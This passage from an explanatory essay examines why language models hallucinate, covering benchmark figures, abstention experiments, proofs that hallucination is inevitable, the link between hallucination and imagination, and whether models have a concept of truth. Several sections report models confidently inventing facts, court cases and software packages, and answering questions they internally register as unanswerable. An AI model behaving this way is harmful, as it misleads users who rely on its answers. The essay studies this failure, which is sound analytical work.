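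These models date from 2025. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the website Live in the Future reported 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate makes sense as a share of the questions the model did not get right, but not of all questions, since it got 57% of those right. It would mean wrong answers to somewhat under 39% of the whole test. Stronger models have appeared since, so neither set of figures gives a rate for the best assistants of late 2026. Rates on difficult trivia also don't measure how often an assistant is wrong in everyday use.

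The fact that a test rewards guessing doesn't prove that it caused models to guess. To find out, one would have to train the same model under different scoring rules and compare the results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did something close to this with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave zero for "I don't know". None of the variations they tried on this training produced consistent gains. The training was brief, with only 504 questions per run, so the result is weak evidence against the incentive account, but it suggests that changing the scoring may not be enough.

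### Do models lack propositions?

The philosopher Jakub Mácha thinks the main cause of hallucination is more basic than ignorance or incentives. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), he develops a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that a language model has "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition".

Mácha separates two problems. The *truth source problem* is that training text doesn't reliably mark which of its sentences are true. The *truth representation problem* would remain even if every sentence were true, because a model represents the meanings of tokens, but only propositions can be true or false. To produce only true statements, a system must represent truth, which requires representing propositions. Models have no adequate way to represent propositions, he argues, so truth cannot constrain what they write. He thinks this explains why they confidently assert things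 that appear nowhere in their training text.

Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to edit what a model has learned. De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model answered "Windhoek", but it was also less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Correcting one entry in a database would not affect another like this. Mácha proposes that models should have a separate vector for each atomic proposition, meaning a proposition whose truth doesn't depend on the truth of any other. The idea of atomic propositions comes from Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*.

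The editing result shows that a model stores facts in overlapping patterns, not that it fails to represent them. Mácha himself writes that models represent atomic propositions, spread over a vast number of vectors, and he cites Bao and colleagues among those who have found directions related to factuality. The experiments with truth directions support this, since a probe trained on one subject could not sort true from false statements about another if nothing in the activations depended on what whole sentences mean. So his claim can only be that models represent propositions in the wrong way.

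Even that depends on whether the right way, which requires independent atomic propositions, is possible. Namibia has only one capital, so "Windhoek is the capital" and "Swakopmund is the capital" can't both be true, which means they are not independent. Wittgenstein noticed that simple propositions can exclude one another, and soon gave up the search for atomic ones. Mácha hopes the search can succeed with models as large as today's, but their size doesn't stop propositions from excluding one another.

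Storing each proposition in a separate vector wouldn't stop a model from inventing Kalai's birthday either. A database with no entry for his birthday avoids inventing one only because a programmer made it report that the entry is missing. Better storage doesn't guarantee that a system will respond correctly when it lacks a proposition.

### Mácha's objection to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic. In a 2025 draft on "propositional interpretability", which Mácha discusses, he proposes to explain AI systems by identifying which propositions they represent and what attitudes they take to them, such as believing them or finding them probable. He looks for these propositions in a model's middle layers, where earlier research located factual associations.

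Chalmers draws on *radical interpretation* to decide what the internal states mean. Donald Davidson devised this method for interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter works out what the speaker means and believes together. David Lewis's version, which Chalmers prefers, also lets the interpreter use facts about the speaker's internal physical states.

Mácha objects that models hallucinate too much for an interpreter to be entitled to the principle of charity, which Davidson's method requires. Under this principle, an interpreter must assume that most of what the speaker says is true and coherent, because mistakes can only be recognised against a background of agreement. Chalmers replies that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many subjects.

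The evidence favours Chalmers here. Charity requires a speaker to be mostly right overall, and models are rarely wrong about things that come up often in text, such as capitals. A speaker can meet this standard while doing badly on obscure trivia, where most people would do far worse than GPT-5. An interpreter can find plenty of agreement with a model on common subjects, though they may have to conclude that it has no beliefs about birthdays.

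Mácha also objects that editing makes any propositions in the middle layers unstable, and he writes that post-training creates these layers. But pre-training adjusts the parameters in every layer, and post-training changes existing representations. Damage from editing therefore can't explain why models would lack them.

### Is "I don't know" just more text?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, December 2025) argues, against the incentive account, that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer always has to produce a next token, so it can't "guess" in the ordinary sense, which implies that it could have held back. Its probabilities reflect how much similar text it has seen, so a low probability doesn't mean the model recognizes its ignorance. Where similar text is lacking, the model produces whatever continues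 the pattern. On this view, rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it another pattern.

Their alternative is a "Licensing Oracle", a program outside the model that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any claim that fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments and conclude that only an external check of this kind can eliminate hallucination.

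But a model that has to produce tokens can still abstain, because "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens. The *Nature* paper has evidence that models can, to some extent, abstain in the right places. The researchers added an instruction to the SimpleQA questions offering half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to scoring right answers 1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. On that scale, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Withholding answers at random should have moved the scores towards zero, so the models must have withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

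The models did not withhold enough answers. When the stated stakes were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. This overconfidence partly supports Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument, because it shows that instructions alone don't make models reliable.

The oracle's success shows that an outside check works when the store of facts covers the question. Kalai and colleagues agree. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. But to show that such a check is *necessary*, one would have to establish that models contain no usable information about their own ignorance.

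### Signals of ignorance

Researchers had found such information by 2022. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was correct. The probability the model gives to "True" serves as a measure of its confidence. This measure is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That fits the statistical account, in which pre-training favours calibration.

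Terven and colleagues started with the same measure. After their attempts to retrain the answering model had failed to help consistently, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original's answers were right. They gave this judge only the question and the proposed answer, and showed an answer only if the judge was confident enough. The results below are for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, averaged over two confidence thresholds.

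| Method | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the first method would give about 156 right answers and 46 wrong ones, and the judge would give about 264 right and 45 wrong. The judge is a separate component, as Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend, but it is also a language model with no store of facts outside its parameters. So a language model can contain more information about which answers are right than it uses when it answers. What the judge had learned did not carry over well enough to be useful on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

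According to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies found mechanisms inside language models that recognise people and things, and showed that models can hallucinate when these mechanisms misfire. For instance, a model might register a name as familiar without having learned that person's birthday.

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied whether ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters would answer or abstain on questions that had no known answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". The option with the higher score matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

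This difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, the researchers turned parts of each network up or down and found that typically about 5% of them affected the choice between answering and abstaining. The parts that favoured abstaining tended to act in later layers than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

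Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the models detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the models chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. It wrongly abstained on 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the models. It also outperformed the models' preferences on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

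"Failure of control" may be too strong. With an AUROC of 0.81, the signal itself is misleading in many cases. When the researchers amplified the parts that favour abstaining, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions but also refused more answerable ones, as one would expect if those parts partly reflect general caution. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. A model can tell from the wording that a question about the distant future is unanswerable, but to recognise that it doesn't know Kalai's birthday, it needs information about its own knowledge. The trained judge is better evidence that models have such information.

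These results suggest that models have signals that could guide abstention, which fits the incentive account better than the view that they have none. They also suggest that a model can have a useful signal and still not act on it, which the incentive account leaves out. Neither kind of signal helps much with the mistakes that reliable authors share.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some writers cite a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any departure from a "ground truth function", which assigns one correct answer to every possible question. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

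Imagine a numbered list of language models and a numbered list of questions, each answered with a number:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each number in the bottom row is the diagonal number in the same column plus one. Model 0 is therefore wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on for every model on the list. A second construction makes the "correct" answer to question n differ from the answers of models 0 through n, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training makes no difference, because the list can include every stage of every model's training.

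The proof is valid, but it constructs its "truth" to make the models wrong. It doesn't concern birthdays, capitals or any other particular fact. The proof applies to any computer program that answers every question, so it would also apply to a system built to Mácha's design, with a separate vector for each proposition. It therefore doesn't support the idea that models lack a representation of truth. Mácha doesn't rely on the proof, and asks why models also hallucinate on tasks unrelated to such constructions.

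Xu and colleagues state several limits of their theorem. It doesn't cover mistakes on problems that a model can solve. It also doesn't apply to a system that gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but one that answers even some unfamiliar questions will be wrong in some imaginable world.

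A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a user a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, a user will see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

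Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to all reasonably short questions and returns a blank for the rest. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody could build it for ordinary conversation. They offer it only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations people meet in practice, which must come from the training data or the methods. Kalai's birthday, for example, is easy to store and look up, and a model that has never seen it can still avoid the error by saying it doesn't know.

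## Is hallucination a kind of imagination?

A model that makes up a birthday for a real person such as Adam Kalai can also make one up for a character in a novel, and it produces both dates by predicting tokens. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that, in a sense, "hallucination is all LLMs do". In the post, which Willison (2023) reproduces, Karpathy describes large language models (LLMs) as "dream machines" that prompts set dreaming. He says the results are usually useful, and that people call them hallucinations only when they judge them factually incorrect. The strongest version of this view is that a model only ever invents, and that whether people call the result imagination or hallucination depends on whether they like it.

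Bottou and Schölkopf (2023), in *Borges and AI*, had already drawn a similar picture, based on the stories of Jorge Luis Borges. They imagine an infinite collection of every text that a person could read and at least roughly understand. Their perfect language model is a machine that reads the words on a paper tape, picks a random place in the collection where the same words occur, and prints the word that follows them there. It has no regard for truth and no intentions, and its only constraint is "narrative necessity", meaning that each word must fit the story so far. It borrows facts that may be false and fills the gaps with inventions that may be true. They conclude that the machine writes fiction, and that people who need facts may have to build separate "verification machines".

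In *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) argue that making up stories is key to intelligence. To understand a historical battle, for example, people imagine what would have happened if the general had chosen differently.

### The same process for everything

This view combines the claim that the same process generates hallucination and imagination with the claim that nothing in the model or its situation distinguishes them. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, moves quickly from the first claim to the second. He observes that a chatbot produces everything it writes in the same way, and adds that no mechanism determines whether a chosen word refers to something that exists.

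A language model uses the same parameters and arithmetic to produce every answer, but that doesn't make hallucination a kind of imagination. The same process produces the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, so by that reasoning remembering a capital would be imagination too. The cases can also differ even though the process is shared. A historian who also writes novels uses the same brain and vocabulary for both, and still knows which book she is working on. A model's input includes the request, so the same parameters can produce different activations for a novel and for a legal brief.

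In real training text, lawyers mostly cite real cases, so treating a brief differently from a novel would help a model predict their writing. This is easy to miss in Bottou and Schölkopf's picture because their infinite collection contains any brief that reads plausibly, including briefs that cite cases no court has decided.

Models do carry some relevant information. In the role-play experiments, their internal estimates of truth often stayed close to the facts while they spoke in character. *H-Neurons* (2025) found neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, even when a model makes up details about things that don't exist. These neurons help separate hallucinations from accurate answers, but they might also be active when a model writes a story on request.

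### An invented court case

The difference between hallucination and imagination may depend on whether the request allows invention. Suppose a model writes, "In *Harlan v. Corvid Ferries* (1987), the court held that a ferry company must warn passengers about a wet gangway." No such case exists. A novelist who asked for a scene in which a young lawyer wins with a forgotten precedent would want this sentence. But it is a hallucination if a lawyer asked for precedents to cite in a brief, because a judge will take it as a report of what a court decided.

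Whether an invented case is a mistake depends on what the user asked for, not on the type of document or whether people like the result. A lawyer may be pleased with a brief until the judge looks for the invented case it cites, and a novelist may find a scene dull even though the model was free to invent it. If the novelist asked for real cases only, an invented one is a mistake even in a novel. If a law teacher wants a practice brief set in an imaginary country, the model may invent every case in it.

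Requests often allow some inventions and rule out others. Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, describes a supermarket app that made up recipes from the items in a customer's basket. One of them, an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas. Customers wanted new recipes, but the recipes still had to be safe. Bown says that everything GPT does might be called hallucination, since the model checks nothing against the world. He still rejects the idea that creativity requires getting facts wrong, because people can invent freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact.

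Licence also differs from truth. If the model guesses at a precedent for the brief and happens to name a real case, the citation is correct, but the model had no support for it. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) suggests that "imagination" may be a better name for hallucination, but he also points out that a correct answer can lack support and a supported answer can be false. He treats creative work as deliberately widening what an answer may contain, not as proof that all creativity is factual error.

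The person who asks a model to make something up can't always give permission on behalf of everyone who will read it. If the lawyer tells the model to make up a precedent and then files it, the model has followed his request, but the judge never agreed to read fiction. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) welcome hallucination as imagination and train a model to give surreal answers, but they also take this problem seriously. They compare the model's answers to stage magic, which deceives an audience that has agreed to be deceived, so they recommend clear labels and separate imaginative and factual modes.

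A hallucination can be a defect even if talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe. Mallory holds that it is such a game, according to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), which finds the view unsatisfactory. On Mallory's view, people treat the chatbot as a character who can make assertions, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. But a judge reading a legal brief isn't playing the game, so an invented case is still a defect in the brief.

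Novelists, lawyers and judges create the rules behind these licences, so a sceptic could still object that licences exist only among people. But the request that applies the rules is usually in the model's input, so a model can respond to it, and experiments can test how well it does.

### Models that agree about things that don't exist

In one experiment, the same made-up concept was imagination for one model and hallucination for another. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked a model to make up a concept in a subject such as physics, write a hard multiple-choice question about it, and mark one of the four options as correct. They then gave the question to a model that had not seen the first conversation. They used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families and 17 subjects, which gave 8,840 questions.

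When the models answered, they picked the "correct" option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In another version, the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept before writing the question. The second model never saw the paragraph, but picked the "correct" option 86% of the time.

Some of this success came from clues in the questions. The correct option was often the longest, especially when the first model had started with a paragraph. But the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried 340 questions themselves. Choosing the option that a model gave the highest probability as a free answer was right for only about a third of the questions written without a paragraph. GPT-NeoX 20B and other models from before ChatGPT did not show the effect, while recent small models did, even without training as assistants.

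So what one model invents on request resembles what another accepts as fact, which suggests that both draw on a similar sense of what sounds right. The models could also tell fiction from fact to some extent. When Zhou and colleagues asked them directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, the models often said no. But they were much less likely to choose "the concept does not exist" when it was a fifth option in the quiz. As in the abstention experiments, the models often failed to use information they had.

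These models are now old, but a more recent study found similar agreement in programming. Programmers build on modules, reusable pieces of code that others have published, and models sometimes try to use modules that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in the language Rust, 55% of the invented modules appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to the same confusions.

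*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models coding requests that mentioned packages or functions that don't exist. The models wrote code as if they existed for 94% of requests about fictional packages in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, but for only 33% of requests about invented Java functions. The request predicted whether a model would do this more than twice as well as the choice of model did. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models hallucinated somewhat more about non-existent concepts with plausible names, though the correlations were only about 0.2. A sense of what sounds plausible helps a model write fiction but misleads it when it writes code.

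### Do hallucinations read like stories?

Another argument for a link is that hallucinated text is more like a story. *Confabulation* trained a classifier on Reddit posts to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of conversations.

| Collection | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
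| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The differences are all in the same direction, but the largest, in FaithDial, is weak evidence about models because people wrote the original replies. BEGIN mixes replies by people with replies by early models such as GPT-2. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the difference is only 0.017, while scores within each group typically vary by about 0.15.

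The researchers take the pattern as a sign that confabulation is closely tied to the ability to tell a coherent story. Their measure of coherence rose with story-likeness, but story-likeness explained almost none of the variation in coherence. The pattern in FaithDial also has a simpler explanation. Someone who adds a personal anecdote to a chat about dogs has written something story-like that the supplied facts don't support, even though the anecdote may be true.

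### The Whiteboard study

None of these studies scored the same response for both imagination and hallucination, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, using a test called Whiteboard. They gave 79 models from 18 companies the same 80 tasks, once each, and obtained 6,229 scorable responses. The tasks included unusual uses for objects, repairs with a fixed set of tools, analogies, hypotheses, code and short stories. Each prompt stated what the model could invent and what it had to leave alone.

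In one story task, visitors had to leave a building without panicking. The fact sheet mentioned raised cracks in the marble floor and a character, Priya, who remembered left and right by touch. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. The sheet didn't suggest this idea, but it used only details from the sheet, so it got the top score for imagination and zero for unsupported detail. In another task, Otto could identify coins by their weight. A model wrote that the weight showed which market stall the coins came from, which counted as unsupported.

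A program computed both scores from measurements such as how rare an idea was, whether a tool was available and whether code passed hidden tests. For each task, Tang and colleagues then ranked the models by imagination and by hallucination and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Of the 80 tasks, 55 had enough variation to compare. All 55 correlations were negative, 54 significantly, and the median was −0.63.

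They also compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores, which gave 189 correlations. Of these, 23 passed all their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that drew better analogies were less likely to treat facts about one thing as facts about another. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

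### Is the negative result built in?

Whiteboard gives credit for imagination only when an idea stays within the rules. One version of the score is

imagination = novelty score × support,

where support runs from 0 to 1. Take two made-up responses that both score 0.8 for novelty, with support of 1 and 0.25. Their imagination scores are 0.8 and 0.2. If the hallucination score rises as support falls, the two scores will move in opposite directions even though the responses are equally novel.

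To address this problem, Tang and colleagues also calculated scores without multiplying by support, and 6 of the 22 negative correlations come from that version. But those scores apparently still draw on signals of support. Another control removes the influence of any measurement that enters both scores, but the main results had no such measurements, so it changed nothing. The main results therefore don't count the same number twice, but a count of supported details and a count of unsupported ones can be near opposites even when no measurement enters both. Tang and colleagues describe the paired skills and failures as "a single operation read from two sides".

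In the third version, they subtracted a multiple of the hallucination score from the imagination score. If the multiple is positive, the subtraction itself lowers the correlation. The correlation for analogies went from −0.72 to −0.81, and the one between hypotheses and wrong citations went from −0.51 to −0.69, although some others became weaker.

Imagination and rule-breaking overlap only partly, and a response can score high on both. One model was asked what would follow if footsteps glowed for a minute, and it described security systems that detect the glow. The prompt had ruled out any extra magic, so the response got top marks on both measures.

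General ability is another possible explanation, since a more capable model may be better at both having ideas and following instructions. Comparing models on the same task doesn't remove this difference in ability. Across all tasks, the correlation was about −0.41, and it stayed about the same after controlling for length and release date. Controlling for capability weakened it to −0.09. Tang and colleagues reply that their capability measure partly measures imagination too, and that the 22 specific correlations remained after the same control.

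The human judgments support the program's imagination and hallucination scores better than they support the link between the two. Two people each rated 6,640 responses, and their average ratings correlated with the program's scores at 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination. But the correlation between their ratings of imagination and hallucination was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.11, so it may be zero. The raters also accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content as licensed, whatever kind of hallucination it was. This fits the court case example, where the kind of content is the same and only the request differs.

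Whiteboard therefore counts against the idea that a more imaginative model must hallucinate more. The evidence that imagination reduces hallucination is much weaker.

### What correlations can show about a mechanism

In an earlier study, *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) found the opposite relationship. They asked four Llama models trivia questions with at least three correct answers, 50 times each, and measured creativity by the number of distinct correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, creativity and errors both rose when they raised the temperature, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often.

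The two studies can both be right, because He and colleagues changed a setting within a model while Tang and colleagues compared different models. These made-up numbers show both patterns:

| | Distinct good ideas | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, low temperature | 2 | 30% |
| Weak model, high temperature | 3 | 40% |
| Strong model, low temperature | 6 | 5% |
| Strong model, high temperature | 7 | 15% |

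Raising the temperature gives each model more ideas and more errors, but at either temperature the strong model has more ideas and fewer errors.

A correlation between imagination and hallucination, whether positive or negative, doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. A shared mechanism could produce a negative correlation, just as good pianists use the same fingers to play more ornaments and fewer wrong notes than beginners do. A positive correlation could come from a setting like temperature that affects two separate mechanisms. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that a causal account would require changing the models.

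In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods that developers use to reduce hallucination. Making a model question and revise its own draft increased the variety of its code and stories in most cases, by up to about 12%. Subtracting the predictions of early layers from those of later ones reduced variety by up to about 8%. Supplying retrieved documents made little difference to the variety of its code. If a single mechanism controlled both invention and error, all three methods should have reduced variety. But the researchers didn't measure how much hallucination fell in the same responses, and varied text isn't always imaginative.

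A more direct test would change specific parts of a model, because a signal that accompanies hallucination need not control it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucination better than chance in models with more than a billion parameters, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction never made the answers factual. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes switching off neurons associated with invented citations and comparing the effect with that of switching off the same number of random neurons. Researchers could then ask the altered model for both the brief and the novel. If it stopped inventing precedents for the lawyer but could still invent *Harlan v. Corvid Ferries* for the novelist, hallucination would depend on neurons that requested invention does not need.

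## Does telling true from false amount to having the concept of truth?

The activations of language models separate true statements from false ones fairly well, at least for simple facts, but a model might do this without having the concept of truth, just as a thermometer registers temperature without having the concept of temperature. Someone who has the concept of temperature can wonder whether the thermometer is broken, work out that the soup will be cooler in ten minutes, and understand that the Moon had a temperature before anyone measured it. Philosophers disagree about what the concept of truth requires beyond telling true statements from false ones.

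### The least that the concept could require

Deflationists hold that a speaker has the concept of truth if she uses "true" so that "'Snow is white' is true" is equivalent to "Snow is white". The word is useful because it lets people endorse claims without repeating them. If Ana told the police a hundred things, someone who says "Everything Ana told the police is true" is committed to all of them. If one was that the bridge was closed, it follows that the bridge was closed.

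Cappelen and Dever use deflationism against critics who say that ChatGPT has no concept of truth. Their quick reply, which has the same form as their reply to the octopus, is that if competent speakers need the concept of truth, and ChatGPT is plainly a competent speaker, then ChatGPT has the concept. Similarly, a detective who has Smith's signed confession to a murder and then learns that the murderer must own a gun should conclude that Smith owns one.

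This will convince only people who already accept that ChatGPT is a competent speaker, so Cappelen and Dever add an argument that doesn't assume it:

1. Deflationism is a dominant view, perhaps the dominant one, among philosophers who work on truth.
2. If it is right, having the concept of truth takes no more than using "true" correctly in a few sentences like the one about snow.
3. ChatGPT can do this. When a user asks whether "Bergen is in Norway" is true or false, it answers "True!"
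4. So ChatGPT has the concept of truth.

They also point out that ChatGPT explains the main theories of truth better than most people can, and they challenge critics who want a richer concept of truth to say which concept they mean.

The answer about Bergen is weak evidence, because a program that replied "True!" to everything would give it too. A better test is whether a model also rejects "'Bergen is in Sweden' is true" and draws the right conclusion about Ana's bridge. Today's assistants handle such questions easily, so step 3 holds if it requires only correct use. Floridi and colleagues object that a model never connects the quoted sentence to snow itself, but this objection concerns meaning and gives no separate reason to deny that models have the concept of truth.

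Step 2 is more doubtful, because it is about what it takes to understand truth, while deflationism is a theory of what truth is. A deflationist can think there is very little to truth and still expect a competent speaker to know what the word "true" is for.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, start from a similar view, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, that calling a claim true expresses a commitment to it. On this view, a model that outputs "P is true" expresses its commitment to P within the conversation. But they also defend a consensus theory, on which a model and the people who rate its answers together establish what is true.

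One of their own examples is a problem for the consensus theory. They expect that a model would come to believe apples are rainbow-colored if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". If the raters agreed with that sentence, it would be true by the consensus theory, but apples would still not be rainbow-colored, which breaks the deflationists' pattern. People need the concept of truth partly because everyone in a conversation can be wrong.

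### Knowing what truth is for

The philosopher Michael Dummett gave a richer account in 1959, which *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) applies to language models. Dummett compared truth with winning at chess. A visitor could learn to sort final positions correctly into wins for White, wins for Black and draws without knowing that the players are trying to win, and she would then not understand what winning is. Similarly, to have the concept of truth, someone who can sort sentences into true and false also needs to know that speakers aim to assert the true ones. A speaker who judges that a sentence is false usually avoids asserting it, just as a chess player usually avoids a move that she sees will probably lose the game.

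On Dummett's account, the answer depends on whether a model's information about truth guides what it asserts. Some evidence suggests that it does. When Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, GPT-5 and Grok 4 withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, though they still answered far too often.

Role-play doesn't count against a model having the concept of truth. Someone who understands what truth is for should also know when people have agreed to set it aside. A chess player who deliberately loses to a child still knows what winning is, and a model that repeats Darwin's mistakes while playing him may still treat truth as the standard when the role-play stops.

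### Can training give a model the aim of truth?

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Things usually get their aims from evolution, as hearts do, or from a designer's intentions, as an orange juicer does. But neither explanation fits ChatGPT well, since it has no ancestors and its designers didn't choose its parameters.

Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they propose that training can play the same role as evolution, since network settings that score well carry over to the next round and those that score badly gradually disappear. They think it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to accept evolution as a source of aims but not training.

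Cappelen and Dever then explain why the model's aim is truth. They assume that people who write on the internet are mostly trying to say something true. Together, these millions of writers produce a largely true body of text, and a model trained on it also produces largely true text. Cappelen and Dever hold that the writers' intentions also help to make truth the model's aim. They compare this to childhood, when people absorb the habit of tracking truth from the talk around them.

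But the comparison with evolution suggests a different aim. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because only pumping helped animals survive. Pre-training keeps settings because they help predict the next token, whether or not the text is true. So truth is more like the thumping, in that it usually accompanies what the process selects for.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss an objection by the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks the norm for a model's output is plausibility, not truth, since models make up evidence for their false claims. They reply that people are biased and irrational too, yet most theorists still think people aim at truth. Their reply would answer a complaint about how *often* models are wrong, but Borg's objection is about what counts as going wrong. An invented court case that sounds real meets the norm of plausibility even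 though it is false.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a way to decide which standard applies. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Imagining also represents things, but it has a different standard of correctness. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without being at fault just because he isn't one, but if he believes it, the belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

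By this test, a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, because its states are defective only if they make its predictions worse. Such a model might even predict its training text best by using a simple but false picture of the world, and the picture would not be defective for being false.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that mostly true training text is not enough, since it might be true by accident. They think a model could acquire truth as a standard if its developers chose the text *because* it was true, rewarded truthful answers in post-training, or connected the model to a camera. They acknowledge that raters may reward answers they merely believe are true, a problem that automatic checkers reduce.

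Their account also explains why a model should be consistent. If its states should be true, they shouldn't contradict each other, because contradictory claims can't both be true. Prediction alone wouldn't require consistency, because the training text contradicts itself.

This is a more convincing account than Cappelen and Dever's, and it makes a reasonable case that today's assistants have something like beliefs. But a state can have truth as its standard in a creature that has no concept of truth. A dog that wrongly believes its ball is under the sofa has a defective belief, and it doesn't need to think about truth for that to be so. (Donald Davidson would have disagreed, because he thought that only a creature with the concept of objective truth could have beliefs.)

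### Are models bullshitters?

Some critics think that models have no regard for truth. In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that a bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts, but always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", or what he is up to. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town's residents that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

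Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is a bullshitter of this kind. As Fisher explains, they distinguish *hard bullshit*, in which a speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, from *soft bullshit*, which requires only indifference to truth. They define indifference as having no attitude towards whether one's words are true, so a system with no attitudes at all counts as indifferent.

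This makes the charge easy to prove but much less informative, since a thermometer has no attitude towards truth either. Fisher objects that bullshitters must also be speakers, and a system without intentions may not be one, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet.

Almotahari makes nearly the opposite objection, that calling models bullshitters may be "overly charitable". Typical bullshitters understand how truth should govern what people assert and ignore it anyway, which is partly why we blame them. If that is what indifference means, only someone with the concept of truth can be indifferent to it. So critics who say a model has no concept of truth can't consistently call it a bullshitter in this sense.

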